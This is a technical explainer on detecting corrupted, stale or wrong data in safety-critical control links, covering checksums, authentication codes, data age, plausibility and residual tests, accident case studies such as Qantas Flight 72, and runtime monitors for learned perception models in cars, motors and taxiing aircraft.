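This figure assumes that every pattern of flipped bits is equally likely. Interference on a real cable usually flips fewer bits. A 32-bit CRC catches every burst of damage up to 32 bits long, because no multiple of the generator is that short, but some scattered patterns pass more often than this figure. The OPC Foundation evaluated its generator numerically for all relevant message lengths and for bit error rates up to one half, and it uses a limit of 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the probability of an undetected error. It warns that at unsuitable lengths this probability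 can be several orders of magnitude above the desired value.

The probability applies to each corrupted message, so the risk also depends on how many messages the network corrupts. The OPC UA consumer therefore stops after a second error within the set interval. With an interval of 60 minutes, a link that keeps running has at most about one detected error an hour, and so fewer than 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ undetected errors an hour. The specification allows this interval up to safety integrity level 3, the second highest of four. Level 4 requires 600 minutes.

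A system that has to tolerate constant errors needs more check bits. Urban (2021), in *Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication in Automotive Battery Management Systems*, describes a Texas Instruments radio link that sends up to 1.8 million frames an hour inside a car's battery. In the worst case one bit in a hundred flips, so almost every frame arrives damaged. A single 32-bit CRC would pass a bad frame about once every 2,400 hours. The design target is one undetected error in a billion hours, or about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ per frame. (The white paper misprints the exponent as −15.) To reach this target, the link combines a 16-bit CRC, a 32-bit CRC and a 4-byte authentication code, and Urban gives the calculated chance of a miss as 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

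A second checksum helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. AUTOSAR therefore requires its CRC to differ from the one the underlying network uses.

Some of AUTOSAR's profiles have only an 8-bit CRC, which misses one in 256 random corruptions. Forest and Jochim (2011), in *On the Fault Detection Capabilities of AUTOSAR's End-to-End Communication Protection CRC's*, compared these CRCs with all other possible 8-bit ones and noted that the specification gave only limited insight into how many faults its profiles would catch. Under the 2024 edition, the user must still show that the chosen profile detects enough errors for the vehicle.

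### Why a checksum doesn't stop an attacker

These probabilities apply only to accidental errors. An attacker with access to the network can change a distance from 25 m to 60 m and compute the matching checksum, because the generator is public. The attacker can also copy the identifiers and counter values from earlier messages. The OPC Foundation's *4 Overview of OPC UA Safety* excludes security from the specification and requires a separate analysis of threats to the finished system.

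A message authentication code closes this gap. The producer computes the code from the message and a secret key, and a consumer with the same key repeats the calculation to check it. If the code is well designed, an attacker without the key can do little better than guess. For a 4-byte code like the one on the battery link, each guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being correct.

The code alone doesn't prevent replay. An attacker could record a genuine message that gives a distance of 60 m and send it again when the gap is 25 m, and its code would still verify. The producer therefore includes a freshness value when it calculates the code, usually the time or a counter that never repeats under the same key. The consumer rejects any message whose freshness value is no newer than the last one it accepted, and the attacker can't update the value without invalidating the code. Both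 ends must preserve the counter or change the key when they restart.

An attacker can still block messages, but the timeout detects this. An attacker who controls the camera computer also has the key, so they can send any distance with a valid code, including one within plausible limits.

### A protected message with a wrong estimate

A learned model can produce the same result without an attacker. If the camera network reports the flatbed trailer at 60 m instead of 25 m, as in the earlier example, the message still passes every test, including the authentication code check. AUTOSAR's "valid" state shows only that the transmission worked.

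The standards give the producer some responsibility for content. AUTOSAR requires a producer with an internal fault to mark the affected data as invalid or to send nothing. OPC Foundation's *7.2 SafetyProvider and SafetyConsumer* provides qualifiers that are 1 for a good value and 0 for a bad one. A broken temperature sensor can often meet this requirement because its electronics can detect an open circuit. A neural network that mistakes a trailer for open road gives no sign of a fault, so the program around it will set the qualifier to 1.

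### Frozen images and data age

Sometimes the model works correctly on an input that has stopped changing. For example, a fault in the camera's driver may leave the same image in memory. The network then reads that image every 50 ms and computes the same distance each time, and the camera program sends each result with a new counter value, checksum and send time. After one second, a car travelling at 25 m/s is using a message sent 10 ms ago but based on an image taken 25 m back.

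Neither a counter nor a request can reveal how old the data in a message is. The monitoring number in OPC UA Safety proves that the producer built its response after the request, but the value inside may have been in the producer's memory for much longer. AUTOSAR's age count starts when a message arrives, so it begins at 0 even if the image in the message is old.

The controller needs the data age, which is the time since the camera took the image. The camera should record the capture time, and every later program should pass it on unchanged. If the driver program instead timestamps each image when reading it from memory, a frozen image gets a new timestamp with every read.

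Here is how age builds up on the motorway car at 25 m/s when everything works. The stage times are assumed.

| Stage | Time taken | Data age at the end | Distance travelled since capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera reads out and transfers the image | 30 ms | 30 ms | 0.75 m |
| Image waits for the processor | 20 ms | 50 ms | 1.25 m |
| Neural network runs | 40 ms | 90 ms | 2.25 m |
| Message travels to the controller | 10 ms | 100 ms | 2.5 m |
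| Controller uses it until the next one arrives | 50 ms | 150 ms | 3.75 m |

The 170 ms timeout tolerates two lost messages in a row. To tolerate the same losses, the limit on data age must be 100 + 170 = 270 ms. The controller tests the age in every 10 ms cycle, so it detects a frozen image within 280 ms of its capture, by which time the car has travelled up to 7 m. In the tightest of the earlier examples, a sideways error of 3 m/s², the car had 0.53 s for detection and reaction, which leaves 0.25 s for the reaction.

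The same limit on message age detects a steady delay, which a timeout can miss. If a queue gradually grows until every message is 2 s late, the messages still arrive about every 50 ms with consecutive counter values, so only their age shows the delay.

When a program combines several inputs, its output should include the capture time of each, or at least of the oldest one that matters. If a tracker labels a predicted position with the current time, the controller will treat it as a new measurement.

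The camera program can also compare consecutive images. Sensor noise normally changes some pixels even when the scene is still, so two identical images in a row are strong evidence of a frozen camera. The controller can only compare the results it receives, which is a weaker test. A distance rounded to 0.1 m can repeat many times without any fault when the car follows another at constant speed.

### Synchronizing the clocks

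The controller computes data age by subtracting the camera's timestamp from the time on its own clock. If the camera's clock is 100 ms ahead, every image looks 100 ms too young, and the controller detects a frozen image 100 ms later than it should. If the camera's clock is 200 ms behind, a normal message that is 100 ms old on arrival looks 300 ms old, and the controller rejects every message.

Computers usually correct such differences by exchanging messages. The controller sends a message at time *t*₁ on its own clock, and it reaches the camera at *t*₂ on the camera's clock. The camera replies at *t*₃, and the reply reaches the controller at *t*₄. If both messages took equally long, the camera's clock is ahead by

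½ [(*t*₂ − *t*₁) − (*t*₄ − *t*₃)].

If a synchronization message and its reply take different times to arrive, the estimated offset between the clocks is wrong by half the difference. With 4 ms one way and 2 ms back, the error is 1 ms, in which a car moving at 25 m/s travels 2.5 cm. A far larger danger is that synchronization stops and the clocks drift apart unnoticed. The controller should therefore monitor the synchronization itself and treat a capture time in the future as a failure.

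A design doesn't need synchronized clocks if the request extends all the way to the camera. The controller sends a number, the camera takes a new image and attaches the number to it, and the other programs pass the number along with the result. The image can't be older than the time since the request, which the controller measures on its own clock. But if the controller waits for each result before sending the next request, the 100 ms pipeline delivers at most 10 results a second, half the present rate.

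## Which wrong values do limits and physical models catch?

Plausibility checks test whether a value is possible given fixed limits, other data or physics. The controller can use them to catch some wrong values, such as the trailer reported at 60 m instead of 25 m. The simplest checks need only a fixed limit, while the most complex need a model of how the vehicles move.

| Check | A wrong value it rejects | What it assumes |
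|---|---|---|
| Valid number | The result of dividing zero by zero | The fault leaves something that isn't a number |
| Range | 25,000, because the producer sent millimetres | The wrong value lies outside the possible range |
| Rate of change | A jump from 25 m to 60 m in 50 ms | The last value was right, and both describe the same vehicle |
| Agreement between fields | A shrinking distance with a closing speed of zero | The fault doesn't distort both fields alike |
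| Agreement with another sensor | 60 m from the camera and 25 m from a radar | The two sensors don't fail together |
| Agreement with a physical prediction | 46 m when the vehicles' motion predicts 40 m | The model and its starting values are accurate |

### Limits on a single value

Computers store the result of an undefined calculation as a special value called NaN, for "not a number". Testing whether NaN is larger or smaller than any number gives "false". A program that rejects distances below 0 m or above 200 m therefore accepts NaN, and any later arithmetic that uses it also gives NaN. The program should instead accept a distance only if it lies between 0 and 200 m, because NaN fails that test.

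A range check catches gross errors, such as a wrong unit, but it misses the false 60 m because that is an ordinary distance. A rate check may catch it. If the speeds of two vehicles on the motorway differ by at most 50 m/s, the distance between them can change by at most 2.5 m from one message to the next. A jump from 25 m to 60 m would need a speed difference of 700 m/s.

The same jump can also be correct. If the vehicle ahead changes lane, the next one may really be 60 m away. If the network never detected the trailer, it may have reported 60 m from the start, so a check for jumps would miss the error.

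After rejecting a jump, the controller needs a rule for how long to keep the old value. If it compares each new distance with the last one it accepted and allows a change of 50 m for each second since then, it accepts a distance of 60 m after 0.7 s. If the limit never widens, the controller may reject correct values indefinitely after a real lane change.

### Comparing fields and sensors

A message may contain both a distance and a closing speed. If the distance falls by 5 m in one second, the closing speed should average 5 m/s over that second. Checking that the two fields agree catches a software error that changes only one of them.

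Checking distance against closing speed is much weaker when a learned model computes both from the same image. Suppose the network judges distance by apparent size and mistakes a small trailer for one 2.4 times as large. It then reports 60 m instead of 25 m and a closing speed 2.4 times too high, so the two values are still consistent with each other.

A radar measures distance from radio echoes, so it doesn't share this error. If the camera gives 60 m and the radar gives 25 m, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The controller can use the more cautious value or stop using both. The comparison must also allow for the age of the data, because at a closing speed of 20 m/s, measurements taken 100 ms apart differ by 2 m even when both sensors work.

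The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, but its automatic trim function, MCAS, used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

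### Qantas Flight 72

A comparison of three sensors can also miss a wrong value if the rules used with it don't cover every case. On 7 October 2008, three air data units on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, were each sending an angle of attack to the flight control computers as the aircraft cruised. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how false values from one unit passed several checks.

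The computers ignored any value that a unit had marked as invalid. Every 40 ms, they also compared the three angles with their median. If one angle stayed too far from the median for more than 1 s, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

For most measurements, the computers used the median itself, so a single wrong value had little effect. Airbus made an exception for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage and sensor 1 was on the left. When the aircraft slipped sideways, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong by a similar amount, which would make the median wrong even if sensor 1 was correct.

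The computers therefore used the average of angles 1 and 2 and limited how fast it could change. If either angle was too far from the median, they held the last good average for 1.2 s. When the hold ended, they took one new average without comparing it with the median or limiting its change.

Airbus's simulations reproduced the first dive with the following sequence.

1. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began sending intermittent false values, including angles of attack marked as valid. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later.
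2. About two minutes later, a spike in angle 1 started a hold at 2.3°. The spike lasted less than 1 s, so the computers didn't reject the unit.
3. When the hold ended, angle 1 was showing another spike, of 50.6°. The computers averaged it with the correct 2.3° from unit 2 and got about 26°.
4. At 12:42:27, two functions that protect the aircraft at high angles of attack responded to the 26°. One commanded 4° of nose-down elevator and the other 6°.

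The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and for almost 2 seconds the captain's control stick had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it began to return to its cruising height. The dive threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment.

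The aircraft had a further check, which compared the commands that two channels in each flight control computer calculated separately. The channels read the sensors at slightly different times, so their results differed during the dive, and the system handed control to another computer. This was the wrong response, because that computer used the same algorithm and the same false data. At 12:45:08, the aircraft dived again, less steeply. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

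Airbus first told crews to switch off a unit that failed in this way. When another A330 had the same fault that December, its crew switched off the unit's air data within 28 s. Airbus then changed the software, which still uses the average of angles 1 and 2 but no longer has the 1.2 s hold. It also compares the three angles in more ways and rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle oscillates abnormally.

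Reviews, safety analysis and simulation had not revealed this gap during development. Neither a single short spike nor a lasting error did any harm, so tests of those two cases would have passed. The ATSB recommends that designers consider different input values in each mode of operation, particularly during transitions between modes. In the motorway car, the value that ends a hold should pass at least the same checks as any other value.

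The accident was the only one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The design therefore met the certification guidance's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for an event of this severity, even though its check had a serious gap.

### Testing a value against a prediction

If the controller has a rough estimate of how both vehicles are moving, it can predict the next distance and use a much tighter limit than 2.5 m per message. A Kalman filter is a common way to do this. With each message, it predicts the next value and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. It then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement, and farther when the prediction is more uncertain.

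The difference between the measurement and the prediction is the residual, *r*. Its expected variance, *V*, is the variance of the prediction error plus the variance of the measurement error. The test statistic is

*r*² / *V*.

If the model is accurate and the errors are normally distributed, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It exceeds 6.63 in 1% of cases, so 6.63 is the threshold for a 99% test.

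Suppose the filter predicts 40 m with a variance of 0.8 m², and the camera network's measurements have a variance of 3.2 m². *V* is the sum of these, 4 m². If the network reports 46 m, the residual is 6 m and the statistic is 6²/4 = 9. This is above the threshold of 6.63, so the controller rejects the value. It would have accepted any residual up to about 5.15 m.

The filter uses a matrix of expected variances and correlations to test several values together, such as a distance and a lane position. For two values, the 99% threshold is 9.21.

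The test depends on an accurate variance. If engineers set the standard deviation to 3 m, the same residual gives a statistic of 4 and the false value passes. A standard deviation measured in clear weather may be too small for the network at night, and the test then rejects too many good values. Even with the right variance, the test rejects one good value in a hundred, or one every 5 s on average at 20 messages a second, so the car shouldn't brake hard after a single rejection.

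A persistent false value can also pass eventually. While the filter rejects measurements, it relies on its predictions, which become less certain, so it accepts larger deviations from them. If the variance grows by 0.16 m² with each message and the network keeps outputting 46 m against a prediction of 40 m, the tenth such message passes, 0.45 s after the first. The same behavior lets the filter recover after a real lane change.

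### A drift that the filter follows

A slowly growing error can pass without any message being rejected. Suppose both vehicles hold their speed and stay 40 m apart, but the network's distance output grows by 0.2 m with every message, or 4 m/s. The filter in this example models the distance as constant and corrects its estimate by 0.8/4, or one fifth, of each residual.

At first the estimate falls behind the measurement. Once the residual reaches 1 m, the filter corrects its estimate by 0.2 m per message, as fast as the error grows, so the residual stays at 1 m. Without random noise, the statistic is only 1²/4 = 0.25. After 5 s the filter's estimate is about 59 m, although the vehicle ahead is still 40 m away. A controller trying to hold a 40 m gap would speed up.

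A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, can detect this because it adds up small residuals. After each message, the controller calculates

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *r*ₙ − δ)

and raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a threshold. The allowance δ is subtracted each time so that the sum tends to fall back to zero when positive and negative residuals balance. A second sum, with the sign of *r* reversed, detects distances that drift downwards.

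With δ = 0.5 m, the sum rises by about 0.5 m per message once the residual has settled at 1 m. With a threshold of 20 m, the alarm triggers after 48 messages, or 2.4 s, when the reported distance is 9.6 m too long. A threshold of 30 m would delay the alarm to 3.4 s and let the error reach 13.6 m, but would reduce false alarms on this sum from about one every 100 s to about one every 20 minutes.

The two tests work best together. The chi-squared test rejects a single false value of 46 m, which adds only 5.5 m to the cumulative sum, but it misses the slow drift that triggers the cumulative alarm.

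A more flexible filter can make the drift harder to detect. If the filter also estimates closing speed from the camera's distances, the drift can produce an estimate that the vehicle ahead is pulling away at 4 m/s. The residual then falls towards zero, and the cumulative sum barely grows. To detect the drift, the controller would need another source, such as a radar that measures relative speed directly.

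### How far an undetected error can go

A useful way to judge such a test is by how much harm an error can do without triggering it. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) studies this for an attacker who knows the model and the threshold and always stays below the threshold. The detection rate for such an attacker is zero by definition, so it can't be used to compare tests.

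They proposed plotting the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. If two tests raise false alarms equally often, the one that allows the smaller deviation is better.

A cumulative sum restricts an attacker more than a test of single residuals, which allows an error up to the full threshold at every step. With a cumulative sum, the attacker can use up the threshold only once, and after that the residual can't average more than δ without being detected.

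For the motorway car, ignoring noise, the chi-squared test allows a residual of 5.15 m in every message. Each message shifts the estimate by one fifth of its residual, so 100 messages can shift it by 103 m in 5 s. The cumulative test allows residuals that add up to at most 20 + 100 × 0.5 = 70 m, so the shift is at most 14 m. This bound also covers accidental errors, including those of a learned model, because it is based on the worst sequence of residuals that can pass the test.

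Urbina and colleagues tested this on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one tank, the controller stopped the inflow when the reported level reached 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m. A reading that was 0.3 m too low could therefore cause an overflow. The model predicted the level from the inflow, the outflow and the area of the tank.

The evaluation used 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. With the single-residual test, only very low thresholds prevented an overflow, and these caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented an overflow with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. That average comes from 8 hours of normal operation, so it is based on only about three false alarms.

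The accuracy of the model also matters. In another stage of the plant, water with a pH below 5 would damage filters and pipes. With the most detailed of three models, an attacker needed over 5 minutes to lower the pH that far without being detected, and under 3 minutes with the other two. None of the models could prevent this indefinitely, so the check mainly gave operators more time to find the problem some other way.

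Urbina and colleagues also used recorded data from a large working water facility with more than 100 controllers. An attacker could alter a signal less without being detected when the model predicted it using a closely correlated signal than when the model used the signal's own history, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two signals. If an attacker controls every sensor and actuator, the readings can match the model perfectly while the process moves into a dangerous state, so checking the residual (the difference between predicted and measured values) does not limit how far the attacker can push the process.

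### A learned model in a fast control loop

Electric motors are a good test of these methods because their physics is well known and their controllers must act very quickly. To set the currents in the windings, a controller needs the angle of the rotor, the part that turns. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS. At higher speeds, the system works without an angle sensor, and a neural network estimates the sine and cosine of the angle from currents and voltages.

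Their test motor runs at up to 6,000 revolutions per minute. The engineers simulated how errors in the angle affected the motor's speed, with limits of 2% on the speed error and 10 ms on its duration. They then chose a cautious tolerance of 3° for the angle. At full speed, the rotor makes a full turn in 10 ms and turns 3° in 83 microseconds, so any check has to be very fast.

If a network outputs the sine and cosine of an angle, their squares must add up to 1, so a sum far from 1 shows that at least one output is wrong. But this check can't detect an error in which the network estimates 50° instead of 20° and returns the correct sine and cosine of 50°, because their squares also add up to 1.

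Predicting the angle from the rotor's motion may catch that error. If the network makes an assumed 10,000 estimates a second, the angle should advance by 3.6° between estimates at full speed. The rotor's inertia prevents its speed from changing much in that time, so the angle cannot suddenly jump by an extra 30°. But if every estimate is 30° too high, the estimated angle still advances by the expected amount, and the check does not detect the error.

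Scholz and colleagues altered the network's inputs to test which faults it could tolerate. With scaling errors, random noise and brief interruptions, over 95% of its estimates stayed within 3°. Fewer than one estimate in 20 fell outside this range, and a prediction check could reject many of these if they are isolated jumps.

A constant offset in the sensor readings was harder to tolerate, even at sizes typical of real current sensors. The engineers also tried four out-of-distribution detectors, which are meant to flag inputs unlike the network's training data. At the largest offset tested, the detectors flagged only about 5% to 65% of the samples. The engineers concluded that such detectors may not be enough and suggested system-level sanity checks for offsets, scaling errors and timing shifts.

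One such check can catch offsets in a three-phase motor without a neutral wire, where the three currents must add up to zero at any rotor angle. If each phase has its own sensor and one reads 0.5 A too high, the readings add up to 0.5 A, and the controller can detect the fault before the network uses the reading. The check misses offsets that cancel each other and a scaling error shared by all three sensors. It also doesn't work with only two current sensors, because the controller then calculates the third current by assuming that the sum is zero.

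## How can a consumer check what a learned perception model reports?

A perception model's output is harder to check than a conventional sensor's reading. A consumer can check a motor's three current readings against each other because the currents must add up to zero, but no such equation connects the objects on a road. A pressure sensor sends one number with known limits, while a camera network can correctly report no objects in one message and twelve in another. Two good networks can even describe the same scene differently, for example by listing a cyclist and a bicycle as one object or as two.

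Missing objects are harder still to catch, because range limits and residual tests need a received value, and an object that the network overlooked doesn't produce one. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) surveyed four fatal crashes under automated control that had public investigation reports. In three, the system hadn't detected what was in its path: a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (a cushion that protects vehicles from a barrier). In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian.

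The consumer therefore has to form its own expectation of what the list should contain, which it can base on earlier lists, another sensor, the vehicle's own motion or a written rule. It doesn't have to check everything the network reports. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car can avoid a collision if it has an accurate distance to each obstacle and a line on the road that it must not cross. It doesn't need to know the obstacle's class, since it must avoid a van and a cow alike. Overestimating the distance can cause a crash, while underestimating it causes needless braking.

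### Objects that vanish or change class

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes model assertions, short programs that take a model's recent inputs and outputs and return a score indicating whether an error is likely. One assertion flags an object that vanishes from a video and soon reappears, because a vehicle on an open road doesn't disappear for a tenth of a second and then return. Another flags three heavily overlapping bounding boxes, because three vehicles can't occupy the same space. For heart recordings, an assertion flags a rhythm that changes from one class to another and back within 30 s.

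Kang and colleagues checked samples of the flagged outputs by hand. Between 88% and 100% were real errors, depending on the assertion, including some that the model had made with high confidence. These figures cover only flagged outputs, so they don't measure how many errors the assertions missed.

The assertion for vanishing objects works well on recordings, but it can't give a result until the object reappears. A controller needs a result while the object is still missing. The controller can keep its own list of objects, predict where each one should appear in the next message, and count how many consecutive messages omit it.

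Suppose the motorway car's network misses a visible vehicle in 5% of messages, independently each time. At 20 messages a second, this gives the following false alarms for each vehicle in view.

| Misses in a row before an alarm | Time to detect a real loss | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 s | 21 s |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 0.20 s | 2.3 hours |

Real misses, like lost messages, tend to come in groups, for example when the sun is low, so false alarms would be more frequent than this. The controller also has to allow for vehicles that leave the camera's view or pass behind a lorry.

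Consistency over time can't reveal an object that the network never detected, or a label that is wrong in every image.

### Disagreement between sensors and modules

A radar may detect a trailer that the camera network never reports. To compare their lists of objects, the consumer first matches objects that are in nearly the same place at the same time. A radar object without a match could be something the camera network missed or a false echo from a metal plate in the road.

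More comparisons help locate the fault. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2023) organizes the comparisons in a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the modules whose failure could make it fail. The monitor then looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the test results. With a camera, a radar and a lidar, three pairwise tests give these diagnoses.

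| Camera and radar | Camera and lidar | Radar and lidar | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Agree | No fault |
| Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Camera |
| Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Radar |
| Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Lidar |
| Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | Any two of the three |

The smallest explanation can be wrong. If the radar and the lidar both miss an object that the camera detects, the table wrongly implies that the camera failed. Antonante and colleagues therefore also developed a version that accounts for each test's reliability, and another in which a neural network learns the diagnosis from examples. They recreated realistic failures of the Apollo driving system in a simulator, where their monitors outperformed simpler methods and added little computing time.

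### A second detector that engineers can analyse

The comparison is more useful if engineers can calculate what one of the detectors can detect. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) proposed checking a learned detector against a conventional algorithm for this reason, and *Perception Simplex* built the idea into a complete driving system.

The algorithm, Depth Clustering, uses a lidar whose beams are stacked vertically. It starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes hits the road, and calculates the slope from each measured point to the next. On a flat road the slope stays near zero, while at the back of a car it rises steeply. A change of more than 10° marks the start of an obstacle. Because this is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues could derive how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the algorithm to detect it.

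Whenever either detector updates its list, the monitor checks whether the learned detector's list covers each obstacle the lidar found. If an obstacle isn't covered, the monitor calculates whether the car could hit it before coming to a stop, and brakes if so.

The guarantee holds only up to a maximum speed,

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*,

where *a* is the braking deceleration, *L* is the computing delay and *D* is the distance available for stopping. In the simulated car, with *a* = 7.5 m/s² and *L* = 0.01 s, the limit was 17.71 m/s for an obstacle as high as the back of a sedan. That corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 m. At 25 m/s, the motorway car would need about 42 m, and so a lidar that reliably detects the obstacle from twice as far away.

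Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the lidar to detect the ground in front of them. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these and left 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected each one and concluded that none was a real miss, attributing 153 to inaccurate labels and finding that the algorithm had split a vehicle into two boxes in the other 10.

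This is a good result, but it depends on the researchers' own judgement of the 163 cases. The count of 7,565 also includes the same vehicle in successive frames, so there were far fewer separate encounters. The test measured missed obstacles but not false alarms, which matter just as much for a monitor that can apply the brakes.

In simulation, the researchers hid obstacles from the monitor's copy of the learned detector's list. Below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the start. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it assumes that messages arrive on time. Weather also matters, because the paper's rule of thumb is that a lidar's range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog.

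Later designs kept the two detectors separate. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a small rover whose safety monitor does not use the cameras. Every 100 ms, the monitor reduces the lidar's data to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45° to each side.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, point out that the 2022 design may still brake unnecessarily for an obstacle in the next lane, because it treats the entire field of view as the car's own lane. Their new design takes the lane boundaries from the learned model. It brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest.

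Safety designs usually forbid a monitor from relying on the learned model it monitors. *Synergistic Simplex* proves that the original guarantee still holds if the lane estimate is correct and neither function depends on the other's output. The monitor must not use any output that also feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then cause errors in both.

The risk does rise if the lane estimate and the obstacle list are both wrong. Suppose a lane fault, an obstacle fault and the new link to the monitor each have a 0.5 probability of passing on an error. With both faults present, the probability of an unsafe plan is 0.75 without a monitor, 0.5 with the 2022 design and 0.625 with the new design.

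I think the independence assumption needs more scrutiny than it gets in the paper. In the simulated car, one neural network computes both the lanes and the obstacles from the same sensor data. Neither output is an input to the other, but low sun could corrupt both, which would be a common-cause failure. According to the paper, neither its guarantee nor that of the earlier design covers such cases.

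### Comparison with the vehicle's own motion

A car can use its speed and steering to predict how its view should change. At 25 m/s, the distance to a parked vehicle should shrink by 1.25 m between messages sent 50 ms apart. When the car turns, the vehicle should move across the image, while a speck of dirt on the lens stays in the same place.

This can reveal an error in scale that leaves distance and closing speed consistent with each other. Suppose the flatbed trailer is stationary and the network reports every distance as 2.4 times its true value. The car approaches at 25 m/s, but the reported closing speed is 60 m/s. When the controller subtracts the car's own speed, the trailer appears to be driving towards the car at 35 m/s in the same lane, which is implausible on a motorway. The contradiction appears well before the trailer is close, which matters because the car needs 52 m to stop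 when braking at 6 m/s².

But if the trailer is moving forward at 20 m/s, the true closing speed is 5 m/s and the reported one is 12 m/s. The controller then calculates that the trailer is moving at 13 m/s, which is slow but possible, so the check passes.

Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, apply the same principle to a simulated spacecraft that navigates around an asteroid with one camera. They object that diagnostic graphs rely on redundant sensors, which can be costly. Their method instead works out what the camera software would produce under each possible fault, given how the spacecraft is moving.

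1. The monitor calculates six measures from the camera software and the estimated motion, including the number of recognizable points, the number that stay still in the image, the sharpness and the apparent movement between images.
2. For each fault on a fixed list, it predicts the range of values these measures should have during the present motion. It makes the same prediction for a healthy camera.
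3. If a fault explains the actual values much better than a healthy camera does, the monitor raises an alarm.
4. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each fault as new images arrive.

The motion matters because the same measurement can have different causes. If there are few recognizable points, the lens could be damaged or the camera could be facing a dark part of the asteroid. In an active version, the monitor also chooses small rotations that would best distinguish between the remaining explanations, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned path.

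The experiment covered three faults: a scene that moved too fast, a broken lens that produced random pixels, and a region with little visible detail. With severe faults, every method identified the cause within 0.4 s, including one that used only fixed thresholds. With mild faults, only the active method, which uses test rotations, succeeded in all cases. The version without test rotations missed the mild motion fault.

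The extra machinery therefore helped only with mild faults. The method also assumes that faults occur one at a time and that engineers have listed them in advance. Testing for a fault such as a dirty lens can require moving the camera, which a spacecraft has room to do but a car in traffic does not.

### Rules written in temporal logic

Many of these expectations concern how long something may last. Temporal logic is a notation for stating them, and a monitor can evaluate the statements while the system runs. Two common operators are G ("always") and F ("at some point from now on"), which can carry a time limit.

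He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, used temporal logic to monitor an uncrewed aircraft as it taxied along a runway in a flight simulator. A neural network read images from a camera on the wing and estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, the angle between its direction and the line. A simple controller used these two numbers to steer. One of the rules limits how long a large heading error *h* may last:

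G( |*h*| > 10° → F[0, 9 s] |*h*| ≤ 8° ).

In words, whenever the heading error exceeds 10°, it must return to 8° or less within 9 s. If the error goes from 12° to 9° and then to 7° over two seconds, the rule holds. If it stays at 12° for longer than 9 s, the monitor raises an alarm. The gap between 10° and 8° prevents an error that hovers around one threshold from repeatedly starting and clearing the condition. (The paper writes the rule with the operator "until", which, read strictly, would also reject a harmless steady error of 9°.)

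The monitor can't report this violation until the 9 s have passed. At the aircraft's maximum taxi speed of 5 m/s, a heading error of 10° moves it sideways by almost 8 m in that time. He et al. used a limit of 40 feet (12.2 m) from the centreline. At 20°, the aircraft would move about 15 m sideways and cross that limit before the alarm. The design therefore also needs faster rules, such as one that allows heading values outside ±10° for less than 2 s.

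Engineers also have to choose the thresholds. NASA's analysis tool SYSAI runs the simulated aircraft from different starting positions and fits a statistical model of where it succeeds. Each run takes about three minutes, so SYSAI saves time by choosing further runs near the boundary between success and failure. In one experiment with the 40-foot limit, only around half of the runs succeeded, and starts to the left of the centreline did better than starts to the right.

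The analysis also showed that the network, which had learned from images taken at 9 a.m., succeeded much less often in the afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow appeared on the runway. A patch of dirt on the lens was harmless in most places but dangerous near the horizon or the front wheel. Rejecting every patch would have raised many false alarms, so the engineers gave the monitor a map of the dangerous regions.

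*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) extended this to more than 25 rules, including the following.

| Rule | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The network's outputs must not stay constant for long | A frozen image |
| The outputs must not jump | An erratic network |
| An aircraft near the right edge must not keep heading right for more than 10 s | A failure to steer back |
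| The system may operate only from 9 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. | Light unlike that in the training images |
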